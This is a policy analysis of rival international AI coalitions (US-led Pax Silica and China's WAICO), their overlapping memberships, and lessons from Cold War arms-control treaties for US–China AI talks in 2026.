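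Chatham House, a London think tank, doubts that the UN can do much more, arguing that the UN cannot override governments, lacks technical staff and tends to weaken its texts until everyone agrees. These are good reasons to doubt that the UN could enforce limits on AI, but they are weaker objections to a scientific panel, which only has to be accurate and widely believed.

### What Pax Silica does

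Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure the supply of everything AI depends on. Its seven founders were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. They signed a declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025 (Australia's Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). They agreed to work together on minerals, energy, chips, data networks and frontier models, to reduce "excessive dependencies", and to help keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands. The declaration does not name China, but Roy's *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (2026) reports that the group wants to rely less on manufacturing centres dominated by China.

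The declaration sets up no secretariat, voting rules or penalties. The *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes it as non-binding. Members join mainly for what the United States might offer them. At a second summit in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US official who designed the group, announced $50 million for an application to speed AI goods through customs. He also announced a joint US–Kazakh zone to protect mineral supplies, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

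Membership of Pax Silica may help a country's case for getting advanced chips, but so far Washington has decided who gets them one country at a time. The group's founders promised only to "endeavor to provide access", so Gulf News' *Pax Silica* overstates the benefit when it presents membership as the way to get Nvidia's chips and advanced chip-making machines. The UAE got its exemption from chip licences through a separate American rule, months after joining. Saudi Arabia negotiated its own AI deal with Washington and was outside the group in January 2026, according to Gulf News' *Major move*.

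The UAE has suggested a platform that would let Pax Silica members verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The platform would be meant to reassure the United States that chips had not reached China, but it could also make Pax Silica useful for governance, because an agreement to limit the training of large models would need much the same information.

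On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. In it they define the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" they want to protect, including ports, power supplies and the knowledge needed to make chips. They also plan five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and the security of "super intelligence". According to a footnote, some participants take this term to mean artificial intelligence.

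The ten signatories were the group's seven founders and its next three members, Qatar, the UAE and India. The countries that joined later did not sign. This may mean that an inner circle is forming, but the event was called a "founders retreat" and later members may simply not have been invited.

### Why the counts of Pax Silica differ

Recent reports give Pax Silica from 22 to 35 members. Some of the difference comes from timing. MeriTalk records Qatar as the eighth member on 12 January 2026. The UAE followed that month and India in February. On 25 June Helberg announced nine newcomers and a total of 22, but said five of them would not sign until later that week. A day later the US State Department named ten newcomers, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

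Later counts differ by one. Yurieva gives 24 signatories. A Philippine newspaper column, *Pax Silica* (2026), also gives 24, but counts countries, and adds that Taiwan takes part without signing. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives 25 signatories for August. The extra one may be the European Union, which is a signatory but not a country.

The Joint Statement on AI Opportunities, which the United States promoted at the June summit, has 35 signatories. Countries could sign it without joining Pax Silica. Bahrain, for example, signed it but is not among Pax Silica's known members. Middle East AI News nevertheless reports the statement's 35 signatories as the size of Pax Silica.

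In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and plan to explore exporting their AI technology together. The statement is closer to a common policy on AI regulation than anything in the Pax Silica Declaration. It mentions secure and trusted AI but does not commit the signatories to testing models or reporting incidents.

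The Philippines' status is also unclear. The column lists it as a signatory, but *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) describes it in November as still preparing to join. It has probably signed the declaration but not a separate framework agreement for a 1,620-hectare industrial hub. Activists oppose the hub because it could displace farming and fishing communities.

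### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation with a permanent headquarters in Shanghai. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) explains that a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also set up working groups and admit observers. WAICO's first priority is to help developing countries gain access to AI through training, joint research and shared technology. It will also match countries that need AI with suppliers and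 support the UN's work on AI governance. These priorities do not include inspecting developers or punishing countries that misuse AI.

Eight more countries had signed by 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to 37. By November it was 38. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that China was the first country to ratify the treaty. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Most of the other signatories had not yet ratified or accepted the treaty, so WAICO had fewer legal members than signatories.

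At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and called for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. They also criticised restrictions on technology and accused the United States and Israel of using AI in the war against Iran. If members use WAICO mainly to complain about the United States, American allies will be harder to persuade to join.

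A treaty makes WAICO more durable than Pax Silica, whose summits a new American president could stop holding. But the United States can offer or withhold chips that other countries badly want, whereas China has few to spare. China's advantage is its cheap open-weight models. If Kenya trained its hospital staff to use a Chinese model through WAICO, its health ministry might well write rules that suited that model. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will respect its members' different approaches or lead them to adopt Chinese standards.

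### Who belongs to which coalition

The table lists the 37 countries that had joined WAICO by August, according to SESEC, and 22 confirmed or announced signatories of Pax Silica. The Pax Silica names come from the founding declaration, announcements of new members and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026), which names Finland, Norway and the Philippines as members. The table omits two or three later signatories of Pax Silica and one of WAICO.

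| Region | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama, United States | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | Britain, European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Norway | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |
| Asia, the Middle East and Russia | India, Israel, Japan, **Kazakhstan**, Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, UAE | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, **Kazakhstan**, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
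| Africa | None | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Oceania | Australia | None |

Kazakhstan is the only country in both columns. Its membership of WAICO is certain, because its deputy prime minister signed the treaty in Shanghai. The evidence for its membership of Pax Silica is slightly weaker, because it was one of five newcomers that had not yet signed when Helberg announced them. But those five probably did sign, since the later totals of 24 and 25 would be hard to reach without them.

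If countries had joined at random, about four of the 21 in the Pax Silica column would also be in WAICO, and the chance of an overlap of one or none would be only 6 per cent. If the European Union's signature counts for all 27 of its members, the expected overlap rises to about eight. Governments therefore seem to be choosing between the coalitions, even though WAICO is open to any state. No member of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, had joined WAICO by August.

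But about 110 of the UN's 193 members are in neither coalition, even if every EU member counts as part of Pax Silica. Bonadio and colleagues found a similar pattern in trade, where about half of all countries had moved towards neither power.

The coalitions also cut across regions. In South-East Asia, Singapore and the Philippines joined Pax Silica, while seven of their neighbours joined WAICO. In the Gulf, Qatar and the UAE are in Pax Silica and Oman is in WAICO. Africa is the exception, with 13 countries in WAICO and none known to be in Pax Silica. If the coalitions become more rigid, regional groups such as ASEAN may struggle to adopt a common position on AI.

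### How Kazakhstan, India and the EU hedge

Kazakhstan signed up to both coalitions within about three weeks. It borders both Russia and China and has minerals that the United States wants. It can accept American investment in its mines and Chinese help with AI training, because neither coalition yet forbids its members from joining the other. The planned US–Kazakh mineral zone suggests that Washington tolerates this, at least for now. The UAE had less freedom, since the United States made it give up AI ties with China in return for chips.

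India joined Pax Silica and is the only one of the five best-known BRICS members (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) that stayed out of WAICO. But it hedged by hosting both camps at the New Delhi summit. India joined Pax Silica during that summit, on 20 February 2026, and China, Russia and Iran signed the summit's declaration.

Roy links India's decision to its improved relations with Washington. Earlier that month, President Trump had agreed to cut the US tariff on Indian goods from 25 to 18 per cent. He also agreed to remove a further 25 per cent charge after India promised to stop buying Russian oil. Joining Pax Silica may have been part of the bargain or a result of the better relationship. Either way, India had given up something the United States cared about, so its gains did not come from hedging alone.

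The European Union joined Pax Silica while trying to depend less on American technology. It signed on 25 June, while the American order cutting Europeans off from the model Fable 5 was still in force. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as contributing to the EU's technological sovereignty. Yurieva reports that the EU first had to resolve disagreements with France. She thinks the EU will most likely remain a member while keeping its own AI law and building its own infrastructure.

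China has since tried to draw the EU and the United States into WAICO. In October it invited the European Commission to join, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources cited by a Brussels news site. In November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. By then China and the United States had agreed to hold talks on AI. Beijing loses little by making such offers, so they are better evidence of its wish to look open than of how much influence it would share.

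### Does hedging help or harm AI governance?

Countries that deal with both camps can pass information between them. If a Chinese model caused a failure at a Kazakh power station, for example, Kazakh officials could warn other WAICO members and their Pax Silica partners, even if Washington and Beijing were barely speaking. Kenya also has ties to both camps. It belongs to WAICO and was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in November 2024, which did not include China.

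Hedging can also give smaller countries more bargaining power. If both coalitions want Kazakhstan's minerals or Indonesia's large market, those countries can ask for better terms, such as a say over how developers test the models they import. But they have to ask for that say, and they may use their bargaining power to get cheaper data centres instead. Chatham House observes that many developing countries care more about getting AI infrastructure and computing power than about writing strict rules.

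The main danger is forum-shopping, in which a government works through whichever institution has the weakest requirements. A country that disliked a proposed rule on incident reporting in one coalition could threaten to work through the other. According to Klerk.ru, Russia already promotes its approach to AI through WAICO, the UN Dialogue, BRICS and several other bodies. Using several forums is normal diplomacy, but it lets a government that loses an argument in one forum raise it again in another.

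For now, forum-shopping can do only limited damage because neither coalition has binding safety rules for countries to escape. But the United States invites its partners to support light regulation, and China offers technology with no published safety conditions. If the two compete for members, each may hesitate to ask more of them than the other does, and binding rules may never appear.

Hedging may also become harder as Pax Silica does more to protect technology. Members that share details of chip production will worry about a partner that also works closely with China. The San Francisco Declaration shows how they could keep sensitive work among a few members and exclude countries such as Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan would then still belong to both coalitions but would have much less information to pass on.

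### Do similar policies mean less fragmentation?

Researchers at Cambridge University argue that the world's AI policies are much less divided than the rivalry between the United States and China suggests. Their AI and Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO) analysed a decade of policy documents, 1,041 in total, from nine international bodies, including the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the WTO, NATO, the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20 group of large economies (Turobov, 2026, *Beyond the AI arms race*). The researchers found that the institutions had similar priorities, including accountability, data protection and preparing workers for AI, although they had expected to find divisions along geopolitical lines.

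In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 of these documents, published between 2015 and 2024 by APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. They used a language model to sort the text into themes, then checked the quotations and developed the themes themselves. They then used network analysis to map how the themes were connected. All four bodies gave priority to the same ten themes, including the digital economy, education, gender equality and climate policy.

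Regional bodies often pursue the same aim by different means, which Turobov and colleagues call "functional equivalence". Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. Under the APEC approach, officials would consider whether the system is appropriate before the bank uses it, and a person would have the final say. ASEAN would have the bank tell applicants that AI was involved. The African Union would want an explanation that makes sense in the local culture. Turobov and colleagues think all of these make the decision open to challenge, so countries can cooperate without identical rules.

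*Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025) found that APEC and the G20 favour letting data cross borders freely, whereas the African Union and ASEAN want more control over data at home. This disagreement divides richer and poorer economies more than it divides American and Chinese allies.

The evidence for agreement is weaker than the number of documents suggests. Themes such as "digital economy" and "AI strategy and policy" are so broad that almost any document on AI would involve them. None of the ten themes is about testing frontier models, reporting incidents or limiting training, the tasks on which rivals would find it hardest to agree. The 327 documents also date from 2024 or earlier, before either coalition existed.

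Turobov argues that the similarities are likely to last because institutions reached them separately while facing the same problems. But the institutions have members in common. Indonesia belongs to ASEAN, APEC and the G20, and the African Union is a member of the G20. Turobov himself notes that the G20 endorsed AI principles written by the OECD. One of the ASEAN commitments quoted in *Pragmatic pluralism* comes from a joint statement with the United States. So some of the similarities must come from governments copying one another's language or writing it together.

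Coalitions can also use similar words for different aims. The founders of both Pax Silica and WAICO want "trustworthy" AI. For Pax Silica, trust largely means buying from reliable partners and keeping sensitive technology away from hostile governments. WAICO's treaty pairs the word with fair and non-discriminatory access, which would rule out many of those restrictions. A program that sorted the two texts by theme might well count them as agreeing.

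To learn whether similar policies lead to similar conduct, researchers would have to study what happens after governments publish them. In the loan example, they could check whether applicants in Jakarta and Nairobi are told that AI was used, and how often a person overturns the decision. AIxGEO studied texts, so it can show that governments describe the same problems but not that they protect people equally well. Governments also may not act in the spirit of what they sign at summits. The United States signed a declaration on global AI cooperation in February 2026 and cut off its allies from two models in June.

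### Is fragmentation acceptable?

Chatham House thinks current conditions make cooperation on AI nearly impossible. The United States has no reason to accept international limits on companies it could regulate at home, and China will not let outsiders examine its developers' models and training. Private companies know far more about AI than regulators do and spend far more on it. Governments also increasingly disagree about basic facts. Chatham House concludes lasting rules may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than working together.

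This case is strongest for binding limits, which would require access that China refuses to give, and less convincing for cooperation in general. Chatham House also describes AI as a marginal concern for decision-makers, which is out of date now that Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold talks on AI. A crisis would not necessarily bring governments together, because if an American model caused a disaster in China, Beijing might treat it as an attack.

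The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* takes a similar view of global agreements but finds it less alarming. It predicts that the rules that matter will emerge in the organisations that use AI, such as banks, hospitals, drug laboratories and city governments. It expects these rules to differ because the organisations have different needs, and it advises companies to learn to work with the differences.

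The two think tanks are mostly discussing different problems, so they disagree less than they appear to. The Council on Foreign Relations limits its argument to how people adopt AI and sets aside chips and data centres. If Brazil and Germany have different rules for AI in lending, a bad Brazilian rule mostly harms Brazilian borrowers, and each country can learn from the other's mistakes. AIxGEO's findings support tolerating such differences.

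That reasoning does not apply to models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack power grids abroad. Limits on those models depend on the few governments that oversee frontier developers, so expanding WAICO or Pax Silica would not produce such limits unless both the United States and China took part.

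## Have rival blocs agreed on dangerous technologies before?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and to ban biological ones, even though each had nuclear missiles aimed at the other. The nuclear agreement has mostly held, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological one, which had no inspections. A later treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer used trade bans to draw in reluctant countries, but this tactic would be harder to use between blocs that trade little. These cases show that hostile blocs can agree when they share an interest, but AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material and much easier to copy.

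| Agreement | Who had to agree | What they gained | Checks on compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Both superpowers, then their allies and other countries | Fewer nuclear-armed rivals, and civilian nuclear technology for the rest | International inspectors track nuclear material | 191 members; nine countries have nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Both blocs | Protection from a cheap weapon | No inspections | 189 members; a large secret Soviet programme |
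| CoCom, 1949–1994 | The United States and its allies | A technological lead over the Soviet bloc | Each member policed its own exporters | Delays to Soviet technology, with some leaks |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Makers and users of ozone-depleting chemicals | Protection from ultraviolet light, and money for poorer members | National reports and measurements of the air | Near-universal membership and a steep fall in use |

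### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets separate rules for the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five may not pass nuclear weapons to anyone. All other members promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

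The superpowers had to agree first, because either could have armed its allies. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, while the United States wanted to keep stationing its own in allied countries. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at one point accepted wording that would have allowed a nuclear-armed NATO fleet with crews from several countries. East Germany and Poland objected and the deal collapsed, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Smaller allies could therefore obstruct agreement even in a bloc with a dominant leader.

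Alberque (2017) shows that American and Soviet negotiators later worked closely to make the treaty's central articles compatible with NATO's arrangements. American weapons could stay in Europe if they remained under American control. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), Moscow accepted this because the treaty would keep Germany from getting its own weapons.

Each superpower then had to get its allies to join. Verdier argues in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that they could do this with threats and bribes, negotiated country by country. West Germany hesitated for more than a year after the treaty opened for signature, and the Soviet Union would not ratify until West Germany signed. According to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, many West Germans thought they had no real choice because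 both superpowers and almost all of Europe wanted them to join. They also relied on American troops for their defence.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. France and China stayed out until 1992, but they already had weapons, so their absence did not stop the treaty from working. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American protection and pressure also persuaded countries such as South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes.

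The superpowers created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) together, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). Its inspectors compare members' records of uranium and plutonium with what they find on site. Iraq showed the weakness of this system in the 1980s by working on a bomb at sites it had not declared. The IAEA has since sought wider access, but members can refuse it.

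The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is under strain. In May 2026, its members failed to agree on a joint text for the third regular review in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to replace New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals until it expired in February. The NPT remains in force without a joint text, so its basic ban still applies even though the cooperation that produced it has not lasted.

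For AI, the NPT is a better precedent for stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading than for restraining the countries that already have them. It did not require the superpowers to give up any warheads. The United States and China might similarly agree to keep models that could help build biological weapons away from terrorists. A limit on training frontier models would be a much bigger concession, because it would restrict their own development. Even a ban on spreading dangerous models would require some sacrifice from China, whose developers win foreign users by publishing their models' parameters. The ban would also have to stop dangerous models before they are published, because nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it, whereas a country that wants a bomb still needs scarce material and large plants.

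### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969. Its nuclear weapons were a stronger deterrent, and cheap biological weapons would mainly have helped weaker countries.

Members can consult each other about suspected breaches or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026), the only regular exchange of information is a voluntary annual declaration.

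The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation whose laboratories and factories employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

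*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of security agreements and their lessons for AI, concludes that the lack of formal verification allowed such breaches and undermined later attempts to strengthen the convention. That is probably right, but inspections might not have caught everything. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, so inspectors would have needed regular access to many ordinary laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets.

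Because the convention has no inspectors to test accusations, it is also hard for an innocent country to clear its name. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, a senior Russian official, accused the United States and NATO of breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories abroad. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that he gave no documentary evidence.

Biological weapons resemble AI more closely than nuclear weapons do, because the same equipment serves medicine and weapons. A data centre training a model to design drugs looks much like one training a model to design toxins. Large training runs are easier to find than a small laboratory, since they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but finding the data centre does not reveal what the model can do. The Soviet government also knew what Biopreparat was doing, whereas a government that signed an AI agreement in good faith might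 not know that a private company on its territory was breaking it.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western governments created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty and did not need Soviet consent. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, the members had to approve exports to the Soviet bloc unanimously, so each had a veto, which the United States used most often. The United States could, for example, stop a French company from selling a restricted computer to Moscow.

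These controls could delay Soviet technology but not stop it. Soviet engineers copied IBM's System/360 computers, for instance, but their versions came out years after the originals. Companies also had a reason to cheat, because they kept the profit from a sale while the whole alliance bore the military consequences. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers and used false paperwork to get it past the controls.

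After the Cold War, CoCom's 17 members wanted to give Russia better access to advanced technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. They dissolved the committee in March 1994. The Arms Control Association (1997), an American research group, reports that 28 countries, including Russia, then agreed on a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. It covers conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

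Wassenaar does not target any bloc. Its members exchange information about their exports but, as an Arms Control Association guide notes, cannot veto one another's sales, as CoCom members could. All 42 present members must agree before the group adds a technology to its control list, which can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. Any member can therefore block a new control, and Russia can use this power to protect its interests. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, reports an analyst's view that Russia would not vote for its own removal.

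Several members have therefore adopted similar controls outside the group. France, for example, restricted exports of quantum technology in February 2024. Like CoCom, the American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chip-making equipment give the target, China, no say. This makes them quicker to agree, but China is much better integrated into world trade than the Soviet Union was, so it has more ways around them.

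A three-year wait is a serious handicap for AI. Nvidia may bring out new chips before a control on the old ones takes effect.

### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to halve production and use of the main CFCs by 1998 and later brought forward a complete phase-out. The Soviet Union joined after winning an exception for factories it was already building.

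Members agreed to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. UNEP's *Article 4* bans imports of the main chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it followed the same limits. The rule depended on a country's conduct, unlike the US chip rule of November 2026, which depends partly on whether the customer is Chinese.

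South Korea, which joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, shows how the threat of trade restrictions worked. Its factories made 36 per cent of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, so it could probably have managed without imports. But it also exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, largely to markets that might have shut them out, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

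Trade bans were not enough to bring in every country. India and China, which together had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, made membership conditional on financial help. In 1990 the richer members agreed to a fund that would pay poorer countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Poorer countries also got ten more years to comply. The OECD can't separate the effects of the money from those of the bans, but it thinks they reinforced each other. Each new member also made staying out more expensive, because outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with.

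Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules, reports that some negotiators mainly wanted the bans to attract members, while others wanted them to stop factories from moving to countries without limits.

The method needs an integrated market, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from exports, and joining a treaty would cost it $1 billion a year. If treaty members buy 60 per cent of those exports and threaten to stop, staying out could cost $6 billion, so the country should join. If it sells almost everything within a rival bloc and treaty members buy only 5 per cent, staying out costs at most $0.5 billion, less than joining would, so the threat fails even if the treaty has just as many members.

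Frontier AI is already close to the second case. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so it would lose no sales there if China banned them. Market access could still influence developers in countries that sell to both powers, and a shared fund could offer computing power to countries that accept safety rules.

Detecting a breach would be harder. In 1993 the members considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. Experts advised against it because finding traces would be very expensive or impossible. Software written with the help of an untested AI model would raise the same problem. CFCs also leave evidence in the air that a secret training run would not. In 2018 scientists noticed that levels of one banned CFC were falling too slowly, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China.

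Technology also made the ozone treaty easier to achieve. The chemical company DuPont announced in October 1986 that it could sell substitutes within about five years given enough incentive, and many alternatives turned out cheaper than expected. Governments could therefore protect the ozone layer without giving up refrigerators. Nobody can be sure that safer AI systems will be as useful as the most capable ones, so a limit on AI could require a larger sacrifice.

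### Did having two superpowers make agreement easier?

The Cold War suggests that rival blocs can reach agreements despite political and economic division. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature during the Vietnam War and survived the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia seven weeks later. The two blocs also traded very little with each other, so they cannot have agreed mainly to protect trade. If they could cooperate on nuclear weapons, the United States and China can presumably cooperate on some AI risks.

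Others think the Cold War was unusually favourable to such agreements. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Interplay Between the International System and the Global Nuclear Order* says people usually attribute the Cold War nuclear order to "a convenient bipolarity and a shared fear of nuclear war". Petrovics (2026) warns in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia would erode the system that superpower cooperation had supported.

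The number of powers is only part of the explanation. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and rejected the NPT for decades, but the two superpowers went ahead without China. New START had only two parties and still expired without a replacement. Frontier AI is also less multipolar than world politics, since the most capable models come mostly from two countries.

The balance between the superpowers may have mattered more. In a review for the international security forum ISSF, the historian Leopoldo Nuti puts more weight on the Soviet Union's fear of West Germany and its growing nuclear equality with the United States. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed when only the United States had the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), argue that Moscow saw the plan as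 a way to preserve American dominance. China could have the same objection to AI limits that would freeze an American lead.

The Cold War superpowers also had more control over the technology and their allies than the US and Chinese governments have now. West Germany depended on the United States for protection, whereas today about half of the world's countries have not moved towards either the United States or China in trade. The US government can still withhold chips, but neither government can easily control a model that anyone can download.

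### How useful are the analogies?

Researchers disagree about how much AI policy can learn from nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons. Many consider an "IAEA for AI", but most of those also stress its limits, because inspectors would have to track fast-changing software controlled by private companies. Governments also lack a shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

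Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can help even where the two differ, because it offers ideas about deterrence and stability, shows which methods failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't make an agreement on AI any more likely to work.

Some researchers think hardware could make AI more like the nuclear case. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker argues that verifying AI treaties could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, favour controls on chips too, but they note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent of a trained model that someone can release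 for others to use.

The choice of precedent also affects how hopeful the record looks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on nuclear arms control because hostile superpowers have spent longest developing ways to verify agreements there. But Baker counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements and only two major ones in the rest of post-war arms control and non-proliferation. Nuclear weapons may therefore be an exception, perhaps because they need rare materials that inspectors can measure.

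One of Baker's two other cases is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it and the NPT as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. The convention's inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, so private ownership does not by itself rule out international inspection. An AI company might resist inspection more strongly than a chemical company, because an inspector who copied its model could take away most of what made the company valuable.

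Cooperation on safety can face the same difficulty. Ding, another author in Hatz's review, studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that more complex technologies required closer technical work and more trust, since each side risked revealing secrets. A warning that a certain kind of AI model had failed would reveal fairly little, but helping a rival fix the failure could mean showing how the model works.

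## What can still be agreed on AI in a divided world?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. They may also start comparing how they test models. But they have not agreed to limit AI development, and neither could yet verify that the other was keeping to a limit.

### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

The talks grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The following week, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. In July, Reuters reported that officials planned to meet in September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). It would be the first such dialogue under Trump,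 although the Biden administration held one round in Geneva in 2024. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington needed the talks because it feared losing the AI race, but would tighten its controls anyway. The United States did tighten them in November, when it restricted China's use of rented chips abroad.

US and Chinese officials had held the first round of talks on AI by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Xi Jinping was visiting Washington at the time, and at the end of the visit the two governments announced the results in similar words. The White House described a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency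 Xinhua, reported a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for "AI-related incidents". Both governments expected the next round by the end of November.

The United States and China disagreed about what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference does no harm in a dialogue, but if a treaty applied only to "super intelligence", the two governments could disagree about which models it covered.

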